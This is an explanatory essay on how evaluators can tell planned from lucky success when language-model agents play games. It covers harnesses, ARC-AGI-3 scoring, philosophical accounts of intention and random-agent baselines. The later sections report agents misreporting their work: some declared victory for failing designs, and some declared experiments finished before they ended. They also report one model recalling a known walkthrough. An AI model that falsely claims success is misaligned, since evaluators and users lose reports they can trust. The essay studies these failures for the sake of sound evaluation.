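# Telling intended from accidental success when language-model agents play games

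## How an agent plays a game and how it is scored

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, repeatedly reads an observation of its environment and chooses an action. Researchers often test these agents on games, from text adventures to video games and abstract puzzles, because games have definite rules and a definite end, and most are hard to finish without some thinking ahead. The usual result is a score, which records what happened in the game but not whether the agent intended it. An agent can complete a required step by accident, or with a false idea of why it worked, and receive the same score as if it had planned the step.

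A small invented game illustrates the problem. The board is a room four cells wide and four cells high, and the player starts in the bottom-left cell. A locked door is in the right-hand wall, beside the top-right cell, and the exit is one cell beyond the door. A key is in the second column, in the third row from the bottom. The player picks it up automatically by stepping onto its cell. The door opens when the player walks into it with the key. Without the key, the door behaves like the rest of the wall.

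In one run, the agent notices the lock, goes up twice and right once to fetch the key, continues to the top-right corner and walks through the door to the exit. In another run, the agent ignores the key and heads straight for the door, but its route happens to cross the key's cell. The door opens, the agent reaches the exit, and it concludes that doors in this game open when pushed. Both runs consist of the same eight moves. This coincidence is plausible because nine of the twenty shortest routes from the start to the top-right corner cross the key's cell.

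Real research environments come close to this. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), a paper on generating training levels automatically, uses a grid world in which the agent picks up a key by reaching its square. The agent must also face the door and select a "use" action. It earns a reward only for reaching the goal, not for the key or the door.

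### Observation, reasoning, action

An agent plays in turns. Each turn starts with an observation of the current state, given as a screenshot, a grid of colour codes or a paragraph of text. The model reads it, usually writes some reasoning, and ends with an action such as "right". The game program carries out the action, applies its rules and returns a new observation. On the third turn of both runs above, the observation shows the player one cell to the left of the key. After the agent chooses "right", the program moves the player, takes the key off the board and marks it as held. The next observation includes all these changes, but the agent may not notice them.

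The details vary between tests. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 34 browser games, shows the model screenshots and accepts one action per turn. It pauses the game while the model computes, because a character could otherwise fall off a platform during a two-second delay. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a collection of text adventures, gives the model descriptions of rooms and accepts short phrases such as "get lamp" as actions.

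A model on its own only turns an input into an output. To play a game, it needs a harness, the software that determines what the model sees, which tools it has and what carries over from one turn to the next. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also counts output checks, failure recovery and stopping conditions as parts of the harness. Ouyang and colleagues give every model a four-part prompt (the game's rules, the role and its controls, the task, and the answer format) and put a record of the most recent rounds before each new observation.

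Cui and colleagues deliberately supply much less. In one short prompt, they tell the model to finish the game with the highest score and to try the help command when stuck, leaving the agent to discover the rest. They found that moving the contents of that help command into the prompt can almost double a model's score. This matters for studying planning because, if the prompt for the key game stated that the door needs the key, an agent that fetched the key would have followed an instruction, and its success would be no evidence that it had worked out the rule.

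Memory can matter just as much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the official harness at the time for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could still see past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Under such a harness, an agent might set out for the key with a good plan and reach the key's cell with little record of why it went there.

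The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, now reports results under two harnesses, described in its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each result depends on both the model and the harness. The "Standard" harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it keeps, so models can be compared under the same minimal conditions. The "Provider Adapter" harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, so it measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed.

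### What remains after a run

A trajectory is the ordered record of one run, including the observations, actions and any written reasoning. ARC Prize's *Recordings & Replays* shows that, for each step, an ARC-AGI-3 recording file contains the time, the state of the game, the number of levels completed, the number needed to win, the action, the actions available, the frame on the screen and a field for reasoning.

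That last field is optional. According to ARC Prize's documentation, developers can attach up to 16 kilobytes of reasoning to an action "for audit or research purposes". ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* explains that the official software trims large reasoning fields to fit the limit before sending them and keeps the full responses in local files. A public replay may therefore omit some of what the original run produced.

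The reasoning trace is the text that a model writes while working out what to do, and often nobody outside the developer sees it. Cui and colleagues report that most current closed-weight thinking models (reasoning models whose parameters the developer keeps private) do not expose their internal traces, so the team studied most of these models through behaviour alone. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 also returned no traces in the default tests. ARC Prize ran it again in a special mode that prompts a model to describe how it interprets the game, so the description comes from a different run than the one that earned the official score.

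Without the reasoning, the two runs of the key game have identical trajectories, with the same frames and the same eight actions. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) describe the same ambiguity in recordings of human players. Someone who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or persisting in a mistake, and an observer can't tell which from the moves alone. Liu and colleagues therefore had people think aloud while they played.

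### What the usual scores count

Picking up the key is a required step, meaning the player cannot complete the level without it. Not every rule of a game leads to a required step. Liu and colleagues catalogued 354 rules in 25 ARC-AGI-3 games and classed 320 as required for completion. The other 34 include conditions for losing and limits on how far the player can move.

A subtask, also called a subgoal or milestone, is a part of a task with its own completion condition. An evaluator could easily make getting the key a subtask, since a program can check after every move whether the player holds it. In both runs, the player holds the key from the third move on.

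The simplest score is whether the agent finally succeeded, for example by reaching the exit. Many runs end before that, so evaluators also measure partial progress. Ouyang and colleagues report a success rate and a progress value between 0 and 1, computed from the game's internal variables. Cui and colleagues use the points that each text adventure awards for significant stages, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also stop every run in their main test after 100 steps, partly to keep an agent acting at random from eventually succeeding by luck.

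Other evaluators choose their own milestones. For the role-playing game *Pokémon Red*, *Orak* (2025) defines twelve storyline events and reports the percentage that the agent has triggered. According to *SpeedrunBench* (2026), earlier projects using the open-ended building game *Minecraft* scored agents by the items they obtained and the skills they learned.

Both runs of the key game get full marks on all of these measures. They succeed, would earn the same points for the key and the door, and pass the same milestones in the same order. Dividing a run into smaller steps shows more precisely how far an agent got, but not why it completed any one of them, because each step is judged only by what happens in the game.

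Another measure is the number of actions an agent takes. This distinguishes some runs that final success treats as equal. For example, an agent that wanders around the room for thirty moves and then finds the key by chance has done something different from an agent that needs only eight. ARC-AGI-3 bases its whole score on this idea.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its design. It has 135 turn-based environments, small games that developers made by hand in the foundation's own studio. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models, and 55 are fully private and used for a competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, an undo command and select a cell by its coordinates. Nothing moves between turns,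 so thinking speed doesn't affect play.

Players receive no instructions. The report's prompt for models opens with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and then covers only the format of the reply. The agent has to discover the rules and what counts as winning. The designers also left out numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They allow only what they call core knowledge, which covers objects, basic geometry, simple physics and the idea that some things on the screen pursue goals. A drawing of a key would break these constraints, so in an ARC-AGI-3 version of the invented game, the key might be a small orange square and the door a grey bar. The agent would have to discover that the two are connected.

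Each game has a series of levels, at least six according to the design rules. The first is a deliberately easy tutorial, and the designers accept that an agent playing at random will sometimes complete it. Later levels introduce new rules or combine old ones, so a player needs what it learned in earlier levels.

An agent's score is based on a comparison with human play. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public came to a testing centre in San Francisco and played games they had never seen, with one attempt at each. A game qualified only if at least two people completed the whole game. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished by the number of actions they used and takes the upper median as the baseline, which is third place among four or five finishers. The baseline was originally the second-best player. ARC Prize changed it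 after finding a level in which one early choice, made before the player could know better, ruled out finishing in the minimum number of actions, so luck affected the result too much under the stricter baseline.

The name of the score is Relative Human Action Efficiency, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rule. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent completes it in *a* actions, then

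level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

An agent that matches the baseline scores 1. It scores 0.25 if it takes twice as many actions and 0.01 if it takes ten times as many. A level that the agent does not complete scores 0. (The formula in the foundation's technical report applies the maximum before squaring, which would allow a score of about 1.32, but the report's explanation and the documentation both give a maximum of 1.15.) Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so reasoning and tool calls do not lower the score. According to the report, official tests stop an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, to limit costs.

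A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a game with five levels, the first level has a fifteenth of the total weight and the fifth has a third. The game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that completes only the first four of five levels can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 66.7 per cent, however quickly it played them. The benchmark score is the average of the scores for all games.

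Suppose the human baseline for the key level is eight moves. An agent that wanders into the key and takes 32 moves to finish the level scores about 0.06, so the rule heavily penalizes trial and error. The two original runs both score 1. Counting actions can therefore reveal an accidental success that took many moves, but not one that took few. The level weights offer some protection against this. The designers gave early levels little weight because a player may pass them through limited exploration or even chance, while later levels usually require a fuller understanding of the rules.

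Outside researchers who want to inspect individual runs work mostly with the 25 public games. It is a little unclear how well these represent the rest, because the technical report describes them as easier than the private games, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set.

### When the level changes

If the key level never changed, the difference between the two runs would matter little in practice, because the second agent could repeat its eight moves and win every time. But suppose the next level puts the key in the bottom-right corner and leaves everything else in place. The first agent goes right along the bottom row, picks up the key, goes up to the door and again gets out in eight moves. The second agent follows its old route and pushes a door that stays shut. It may then look around, see the key and work out the rule, or it may decide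 that the door needs another push, perhaps from a different angle, since pushing worked before. Both agents got the same score on the first level, but that score is a good predictor of only the first agent's performance on the second.

ARC Prize's analysts found that a model had completed a first level with a mistaken theory of what one of its actions did. It kept using that theory in the second level, where the real rule mattered, and never recovered. The analysts thought the early win made things worse by giving the model a reason to be confident in the wrong rule.

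## What makes a success intended

The model that carried a mistaken theory into its second level had acted on that theory in its first. Its first win differs from both a well-planned win and the lucky win of an agent that walks over a key without noticing it. Sorting successes into luck and planning is therefore too coarse, and four classes work better. They apply to single required steps, because one run can contain steps of several kinds. The class depends on the agent's state just before the move.

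| Class of success | What the agent aimed at | What it predicted | What it believed about the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Something other than the step | Nothing that included the step | Anything or nothing, since the belief played no part in the move |
| Exploratory | Finding out what the action does | Nothing definite | Nothing yet, or several open guesses |
| Intended, on a false account | The step | That the step would happen and would help | Something wrong, or next to nothing |
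| Intended, on an adequate account | The step | That the step would happen and would help | Something right, as far as the levels in question require |

On the third move of the key game, the player steps right onto the key's cell. The success is accidental if the agent was heading for the door and the cell lay on its route. It is exploratory if the agent saw an unfamiliar shape and stepped onto it to find out what would happen. An agent with a false account might take the shape for a floor switch that unlocks the door from a distance, so it goes there on purpose and expects the door to open afterwards, which it does. An agent with an adequate account expects to carry the key away and knows that the door opens only for a player who has it.

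In this level, the belief in a switch does the agent no harm. But suppose a later level contains a cell that makes the player drop whatever it is carrying. The agent that believes in the switch has no reason to avoid that cell, and it will arrive at a locked door.

An adequate account can be incomplete. Whether the door uses up the key matters in a level with two doors but not in a level with one. The same belief can therefore be adequate for one set of levels and false for another, so anyone who uses these classes has to specify which levels they mean.

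The class also depends on how one describes the step. Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) describes a man who boards a plane marked "London" to fly to London, England, but the plane is going to London, Ontario. He intentionally boards the plane marked "London", which is the plane going to Ontario, but he does not intentionally board a plane to Ontario. The same is true of the agent that ignores the key. It moves right intentionally, and by doing so it picks up the key, but it does not pick up the key intentionally.

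### Aiming, understanding and learning

It is easy to confuse whether the agent aimed at the step, whether it understood the rule when it took the step, and whether it came to understand the rule afterwards. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others.

Suppose the agent walks over the key by accident, then notices in the next observation that the shape is gone and the game marks it as held. By the time it reaches the corner beside the door three moves later, it has worked out what the key is for. It picked up the key accidentally, but it opens the door intentionally and with an adequate account of why the key works. By contrast, the agent that believes in the switch aimed at the key's cell but may never find out why its plan worked. An agent can also understand the rule without aiming at the step. It may know that the door needs a key but mistake the real key for decoration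 and cross it on the way to another object.

An agent can pick up the key by accident and still learn the rule, so a correct explanation of the rule at the end of a run does not show that the agent fetched the key on purpose. Finding when a player recognises a rule is a separate problem with its own methods.

Jean Piaget's *Success and Understanding*, first published in French in 1974, examines the gap between doing something and knowing why it works. *Jean Piaget 1968-1979*, a French survey of the psychologist's late research, describes an experiment in which children had to build a crossing between two boxes, using planks that sometimes needed a counterweight to stay up. The youngest children got some planks to hold through small adjustments that they could not describe afterwards. Some said that a plank stayed up because they had put it down gently. When such a construction collapsed,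 a child might rebuild it with an extra block, hoping that the added weight would fix it.

Older children, at six or seven, knew that a tilting domino pushes over the next one, and that the two must not stand too far apart. But they predicted that the fourth or fifth domino in a row would stay up because it was too far from the first. They understood the rule for a single push but could not yet apply it to a series of pushes. This is close to the difference between knowing what a key does and planning a route that uses one.

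Piaget thought that people are normally aware of their goal and the result, but become aware of the means only if the action fails or they have some other reason to wonder how it worked. If that is right, success can slow learning, because it removes one reason to examine the means. In a task with mirrors, however, the oldest children first deduced where two mirrors had to stand to send light onto a screen, and only then made fine adjustments by hand. According to the survey, Piaget held that understanding makes people better at predicting and lets them plan at once in a new situation.

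The main weakness of this evidence is that Piaget judged understanding largely by what children said. He accepted that they might represent their actions without words, so some may have understood more than they could explain. His experiments show that children can succeed at a task without correctly explaining how they did it, but are less conclusive about what those children knew.

### Luck, control and competence

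An intended success is a step that the agent aimed at and that came about roughly as it expected. Philosophers of action have found the second condition much harder to state than the first.

On the standard causal view, which Davidson helped to establish, a person acts with an intention when they want something, believe that the action will bring it about, and act because of that desire and belief. The last condition is essential. Someone might want a tastier stew and believe that sage would improve it, but add sage thinking it is parsley. They have the right desire and belief and do the right thing, but they do not add the sage for that reason.

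Requiring that the person's intention cause the result is not enough, because it can do so in a strange way. Davidson repeats an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted the death and caused it, yet it is doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally. David Armstrong proposed that a result is intentional only if events roughly follow the course the person had reasoned out, which would exclude this case.

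Davidson described a case in which the unusual causal step happens inside the person. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement they would have justified, but he never chose to let go. Philosophers call such a sequence a deviant causal chain.

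Both kinds can occur in the key game. Suppose the agent knows that the door needs the key but misreads the grid and places the key one column too far to the right. It sets off for the wrong cell, picks up the key on the way, and finishes in the usual eight moves. The agent had the right aim and understood the rule, but it picked up the key accidentally, as a side effect of moving toward another cell. The climber's counterpart requires a fault in the harness. The agent wants the key and writes such a long reply about how to get it that the harness cuts the reply off and enters the default move "right", which happens to pick up the key. The agent got the key because it wanted it, but it didn't choose the move.

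Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how desires and beliefs must cause an action for it to be intentional. *On deviant causal chains* replies that nobody needs a general criterion. This is attractive in practice, since most people can see what went wrong with the pigs, the climber and the misread grid without one. But they can see it only because each description includes what the person or agent had in mind. Someone who saw only the eight moves could not pick out the run with the misread grid.

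Alfred Mele and Paul Moser attempted a full definition in 1994, which Shepherd (2021) quotes and examines in *The Shape of Agency*. Roughly, it requires that a plan guide the action, that the route be a reliable way to succeed, and that this reliability depend on the person's own control. The action must also either unfold much as the person's evidence suggested or display a reliable skill.

The requirement of control is meant to exclude luck, even when the odds are good. In one of Mele and Moser's cases, Mike wins money if he rolls anything except two sixes. He has a 35 in 36 chance, plans to win by rolling something else, and does. Mele and Moser deny that he won intentionally, because he has no control over how the dice land. Shepherd disagrees, comparing Mike with a basketball player who makes 92 per cent of his free throws. The player sometimes misses even though he has done everything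 he can, because a usually reliable process misfires. If reliability is all that anyone can ask of the player, Shepherd sees no good reason to ask more of Mike, though he admits that this sounds odd. The dispute matters for easy levels. For example, an agent that plans only to wander around a room of sixteen cells until it has the key will nearly always get it. Shepherd could count that success as intentional, but Mele and Moser probably could not.

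In another of Mele and Moser's cases, Ann gives men blue admission slips from her left pocket. The slip she gives Harry is really white litmus paper that turns blue when a hand touches it, so he gets a blue slip, as she intended, but through a process she knew nothing about. Mele and Moser treat this as a coincidence. The agent that mistakes the key for a switch is also wrong about the process, but its method works every time on this level. The part of the definition about reliable skill allows for people who do something dependably with a wrong idea of how it works. "Intended on a false account" is therefore a separate class, but a success belongs there only if the method would have worked in at least somewhat different circumstances. Otherwise, the success is closer to an accident.

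Ernest Sosa, who works mainly on knowledge, credits an archer with hitting the target only if the hit is due to competence. A skilful shot can hit the target without hitting it because of the skill, for example if one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. The difficulty is that a hit due to competence may still have been fragile. If the archer happened to shoot during a brief calm between gusts, the hit was due to competence, but the same shot would have missed a moment later.

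Quillien proposes in *Luck and intentional action* that ordinary people call an outcome intentional when the agent's desire for it was a strong cause of it. A cause is strong when the outcome would not have happened without it and it would still have produced the outcome in slightly different circumstances. In his experiments, when people denied that a lucky outcome was intentional, they also denied that it happened because the agent wanted it.

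In one scenario he discusses, Joan wants to kill Bill and pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random. Only box eight contains poison. It opens, and Bill dies. People tend to say that Joan killed Bill intentionally but did not open box eight intentionally, even though his death depended on that box. A game agent can likewise intend to win, and win, without intending a step that winning required.

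However, everyday judgements of intention are sometimes an unreliable guide, because moral disapproval can influence them. Most people deny that a novice who hits a target by luck did so intentionally, but in one experiment people said that a novice who killed his aunt with an equally lucky shot had killed her intentionally. Moral disapproval is irrelevant to whether an agent meant to pick up a key, so an evaluator needs a narrower definition of "intentional".

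### Hard cases

Suppose the agent has seen the level before, perhaps in its training data, and recalls a list of eight moves. It aims to finish the level and predicts that the list will work, but it never thinks about the key. Like Joan, it intends the end but not the means, so picking up the key is accidental under the definition, even though nothing about the run is random. If the agent instead recalls the advice "take the key to the door", it fetches the key on purpose and on an adequate account. Getting the rule from a text doesn't change how the success is classified, but it does change what the run is evidence for, because using a rule is easier than discovering one.

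A habit of picking up every item is harder to classify. An agent with this habit aims at the key and correctly predicts that it will end up holding it, but has only a vague belief about why this helps, namely that items tend to be useful. The pick-up is intended, but it belongs with the steps taken on a false or missing account. In a level where the key matters, the habit looks just like foresight. The difference shows when the key serves no purpose, because an agent with the habit still picks it up. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes such a level, one without a door, in its tests.

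If an agent presses an unknown button to see what it does and the level ends, the success is exploratory, however good the score, because the agent made no definite prediction. But agents often have a guess, and it isn't obvious how confident a guess must be to count as a prediction. Davidson discussed a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten legible carbon copies but is not at all sure that he is succeeding. Davidson thought that if the man does produce them, he does so intentionally. Shepherd and Carter (2022) report the reply that this success is too lucky to be intentional, and that one critic compared it to buying a lottery ticket. An experiment that Quillien cites favors Davidson's view. Participants read about Earl, an excellent bowler who wrongly believes that the pins are made of stone and that he has almost no chance of knocking them down. He knocks them down easily, and most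 participants said that he did it intentionally.

The agent's reason for choosing an action is therefore a better test of intent than its confidence. If it pressed a button to get the result it had guessed, the success is intended, though the explanation behind the guess may be shaky. If it pressed the button to gain information, and learning that the button does nothing would have been just as useful, the success is exploratory. Many moves serve both purposes, and some of them should be left undecided.

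Some plans work because the level makes their mistakes harmless. An agent might fetch the key for the right reason but believe the room is five cells high. It moves up twice from the key's cell, and the second move runs into the top wall, which wastes one action but changes nothing else. It then goes right to the door and out. The agent's map was wrong, but its account of the door was adequate, so picking up the key and opening the door are still intended successes. The same error would have been fatal if the top wall had been a pit.

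If the environment contributes enough to a success, the success can no longer be credited to the plan. Shepherd imagines that the basketball player LeBron James sets out for Los Angeles but goes to the wrong airport and boards the wrong plane, which strong winds carry to Los Angeles anyway. He arrives where he meant to go, but hardly intentionally. There is no sharp boundary between cases like this and cases where the environment helps but the success is still intended.

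### Whether a language model can intend anything

All four classes assume that an agent can aim at something, and one may object that a language model cannot. On this view, intentions require real desires and beliefs, and perhaps consciousness, whereas a model produces likely continuations of text. When it writes "I will fetch the key", it produces the kind of sentence people write before they fetch keys. Evidence from a game cannot refute this objection, because its defenders can accept every move and sentence in the record and still deny that the model intended anything.

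The usual working approach is to define intention by what it predicts. Arghal and colleagues explain that philosophers and economists have long justified talk of goals by its power to predict and explain behaviour. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues turned an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett into a formal measure. Roughly, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps predict what the system does.

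In the key game, the agent may have been after the key or only heading for the door. Both assumptions fit the original level, but they predict different routes once the key moves to the bottom-right corner. If the agent keeps fetching the key as the level changes, it aims at the key in the sense that matters for predicting its play. The same method can test the agent's account of the rule, using changes that would affect a carried key but not a switch.

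This reply makes no claim about what, if anything, the model experiences, or about whether it wants the key in the way a person would. That matters little for evaluating planning. A more serious problem is that these predictions describe what an agent tends to do, while the question is often about one particular move. The agent that misread the grid would also go after the key in new levels, and would often get there on purpose, but its pick-up in the original run was still an accident. As with the climber, a definition based on tendencies cannot distinguish that move from a planned one.

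Failures in changed levels are also ambiguous. An agent may fail to reach the key because it never aimed for it, or because it aimed for it and got lost. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by having GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids that it could see in full. They trained a small neural network to reconstruct each grid from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The reconstructions were blurry but usually put the player and the goal near their true positions. The team then checked the moves that were mistakes on the real grid against the reconstructed one. On average, 58 per cent of these were good moves on the reconstructed grid, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal with a wrong idea of where things were.

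The figure probably overstates how well the reconstructed maps explain the model's mistakes. On most maps, one or two of the four possible moves are optimal, so a fair share of the mistakes would be optimal by chance even on an unrelated map. The model's moves also matched the best route on the real grid somewhat more often than the best route on the reconstructed one. When the team altered the activity at the positions from which they had read the maps, one layer of the network at a time, the model's choices did not change. The model's activity contained information about its own location and the goal's, but the experiment did not establish that the model used this information to choose its moves.

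## What a game score says about planning

An evaluator who has only a score can still ask how likely the same result would have been without planning. A success is weak evidence of planning if an agent choosing at random would often have done as well, and stronger evidence if a random agent would almost never have succeeded, although explanations other than planning remain.

### The probability of a lucky step

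Suppose an agent is in a place where a required step is possible, and a random choice of action produces the step with probability *p* on each turn. One choice fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* choices in a row all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of hitting the step at least once in *n* turns is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose an agent has 12 possible actions, only one of which opens a chest, and it spends five turns beside the chest. If it picks actions at random, it opens the chest with probability 1 − (11/12)⁵, or about 0.35. If the level has three such chests and the agent spends five turns at each, it opens all three with probability 0.35³, or about 0.04.

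Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much these successes are worth. Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking it equally likely that the agent is a planner, which opens each chest 90 per cent of the time, or a random agent. After one opened chest, the probability that it is a planner is

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.35) ≈ 0.72.

After three opened chests, it is

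0.90³ / (0.90³ + 0.35³) ≈ 0.94.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability. An evaluator who initially gave planning a probability of 0.1 would reach about 0.22 after one chest and 0.65 after three.

The calculation assumes that the random agent has the same chance on every turn. An agent with no plan that never repeats a failed action would do slightly better, opening a chest with probability 5/12, or 0.42. The calculation also treats the three chests as independent, but in many games one lucky event, such as a fall through a trapdoor, can carry the player past several obstacles at once. Finally, it assumes the evaluator looked at one run. If a random agent plays ten times and somebody reports only the best run, the probability that this run includes all three chests is about 0.36, not 0.04.

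Success on a forgiving level doesn't help distinguish planning from chance. With fifty turns beside a chest instead of five, the random agent opens it with probability 0.99, and a planner can hardly do better. The same problem arises if most actions work or if the level allows unlimited retries. This is one reason Cui and colleagues stop their text adventures after 100 steps.

The most questionable assumption is that the agent must be either a planner or random. It might instead have a habit of trying every action on every object it meets. Three successes count against random play, but if the habit also opens 90 per cent of chests, they leave the evaluator exactly as unsure between habit and planning as before. The same is true of an agent that opens the chests on purpose but is wrong about why its method works.

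### Measured chance floors

Nobody can work out *p* by hand for most games, because the useful actions change from one position to the next. An easier method is to let a random agent play and record its score, which is the chance floor of the task. Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *CogArena* for ten psychology experiments that agents take in a web browser, including a foraging game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Their random agent, a short program that presses a random valid key on every trial, ran ten sessions of each experiment.

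The random agent finished all one hundred sessions. None of the four inexpensive language models in the main test matched that, mostly because they declared an experiment finished before it had ended. On the overall score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines completion, accuracy and resemblance to human behaviour, the random agent averaged 31.3. About half of those points are credit for finishing. One of the models, a version of Qwen3, averaged 26.4 over all its sessions, so a reader who took zero as the floor would have credited it with some ability when it had scored below random key-pressing. (In the sessions that produced enough data to judge its behaviour, it averaged 48.3.)

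Running the random agent also exposed faults in the scoring. One check for the prisoner's dilemma originally required only that the player cooperate at least once, which random play almost guarantees. Fernandez and colleagues replaced it with a check that the player cooperates more than half the time after the opponent has cooperated. In a game about combining elements, they raised two thresholds above what random play achieves. They dropped a third check, meant to detect a preference for elements that allow many further combinations, because random play picked such elements often enough to pass. In the revised version, the random agent passes each check in fewer than half of its sessions.

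In the foraging experiment, the player harvests a patch with shrinking returns and has to decide when to move on. All four models scored below chance because they almost never moved on. They were following a consistent policy that did worse than random switching, so a score below chance is not a sign of random behaviour.

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model agents with several simple policies in a game about designing drones. The agent divides protection among seven components, tests up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, and submits a final design. Its score is the percentage of 1,000 drones with that design that survive. The agent sees damage only on the drones that return. In one group of scenarios, a working antenna reveals the drone to enemy radar, so most survivors have damaged antennas. Protecting the antenna is a mistake in these scenarios, but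 the damage on survivors can make it look sensible.

| Method | Drones surviving (%) |
|---|---|
| Submit the initial design unchanged | 49.0 |
| Choose the protection values at random | 52.0 |
| Give every component the same high value | 52.7 |
| Test random designs, then let a language model choose | 57.5 |
| Best of 30 language-model agents (Claude Opus 4.5) | 68.0 |
| Best possible, depending on the scenarios | 78–85 |

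The simple policies' scores overlap those of the weaker agents. A survival rate of 55 per cent is only three points better than a random design achieves. Even the best agent covered only about half the distance between the random design's 52 per cent and the ceiling of 82. The fourth policy is especially useful for studying planning, because the language model analysed the results but did not choose what to test. If the same model does better when it also chooses the tests, the difference is a rough measure of how much its choices helped.

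A random agent may also be too weak a baseline, because a model can beat it easily and still plan its search less well than a simple script. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple scripts that first search and then use the best option found beat language models on every task and at every budget of moves. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested five models on simulated laboratory work, where a high reading may come from a good candidate or a lucky measurement. Three models spent most of their budget re-testing candidates, while another relied too heavily on single readings on an artificially generated problem. On that problem, all five ended with a worse choice than a basic scripted strategy.

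### Success without an explanation

Chen and colleagues also asked each agent to report why its design should work, and had language models grade the reports against the true mechanism. Only 5 to 7 per cent of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning. In the more complicated scenarios, just two runs came close to the best possible survival rate, and both scored zero for causal reasoning. These percentages are rough, because the graders agreed only moderately on causal reasoning and an agent may understand more than it puts in a report.

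The designs give some support to the low grades without relying on a grader. In about 10 per cent of 504 sessions with the antenna scenarios, the agent tried a suitably low level of antenna protection and then submitted a much higher one. One Claude Opus 4.5 agent reached 70 per cent survival with the antenna value at 5, then went back up and submitted 10. An agent that knew why the low value helped would have had a good reason to keep it. Some of these agents may have distrusted a good result from a small batch, but they could have tested it again.

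An agent's claim of success should not be used in place of the score. In 39 sessions, the agent declared victory for a design that fell clearly short of the winning threshold. GLM-4.7 declared victory before the final result arrived, for a design that achieved 50.1 per cent survival against a threshold of 75. These sessions are a small share of the roughly 2,500 that the study's design implies, but they came from several models.

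### The rotating room

Luck is easier to measure over many runs than to identify in one. *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited*, a June 2026 blog post by derekjames, describes a homemade game in which this problem had come up repeatedly. The game has ten rooms, and the central one rotates. The central room has two openings, and the player can pass through one only when it lines up with a doorway in the next room. A crank in another room turns the central room, but the player must first find the crank's handle. A diagram beside the crank marks open passages in green and closed ones in red.

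Models up to Claude Opus 4.8 did badly. Some treated the diagram itself as the puzzle, and others interpreted the crank as changing the exits of the room they were in. Even those that connected the crank with the rotating room usually misread the diagram. A green mark at the south means that someone in the room to the south can now enter the rotating room, but the models looked for a new exit on the south side of their own room. They still sometimes got through "by sheer luck", as derekjames put it, which isn't surprising. If the room turns a quarter circle at a time, any given doorway is open in two of its four positions.

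By August, Claude Opus 5 had completed the whole game in 76 turns, compared with 48 for a perfect player. In the central puzzle, it first guessed that the crank turned the entrance hall, but gave up the idea when it checked the hall and found nothing changed. It then guessed that the crank opened a lock elsewhere, so it turned the crank again and went to look at the lock, noting that it could also check the archway on the north side of the hall on the trip. The lock was still closed, but when the agent came back through the hall, the northern passage was open. It then correctly recorded how the crank worked.

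So the agent opened the passage while testing a false theory about something else. It also meant to check the archway, so the success was partly exploratory. But the success was not intended, because the agent did not predict that the passage would open. Any later use of the crank could be intended, because by then the agent had the rule right. A record showing only that the agent had passed the rotating room would not show this change.

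Before accepting the result, the game's author checked whether hints or solutions had leaked between parts of the harness and found none. The author then went through the agent's guesses and actions in order. Another puzzle, which involved focusing light through a magnifying glass, was particularly informative. The agent went through three wrong hypotheses and seven failed turns before solving it, and the author would have been more suspicious of a perfect first attempt.

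This is almost the opposite of the reasoning behind ARC-AGI-3's score, which penalizes every wasted move. Both make sense, because mistakes followed by corrections are evidence that the agent did not know the answer, and finishing in fewer moves is better evidence of skill when it could not have known. However, the case is a single run, judged by the person who built both the game and the harness. The harness also made the agent state and update hypotheses as it played, so the agent's record is more explicit than most.

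### Remembered and leaked solutions

An agent can score far above chance because it already knows the solution. TALES, a collection of text adventures assembled by Cui and colleagues, has a Jericho section of 54 human-written games. These include classics such as *Zork*, for which walkthroughs have long been public. GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9 out of 100 on the Jericho games in its first 100 steps and 66.9 after 500. Its reasoning summary for the first step of *Zork I* included the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough".

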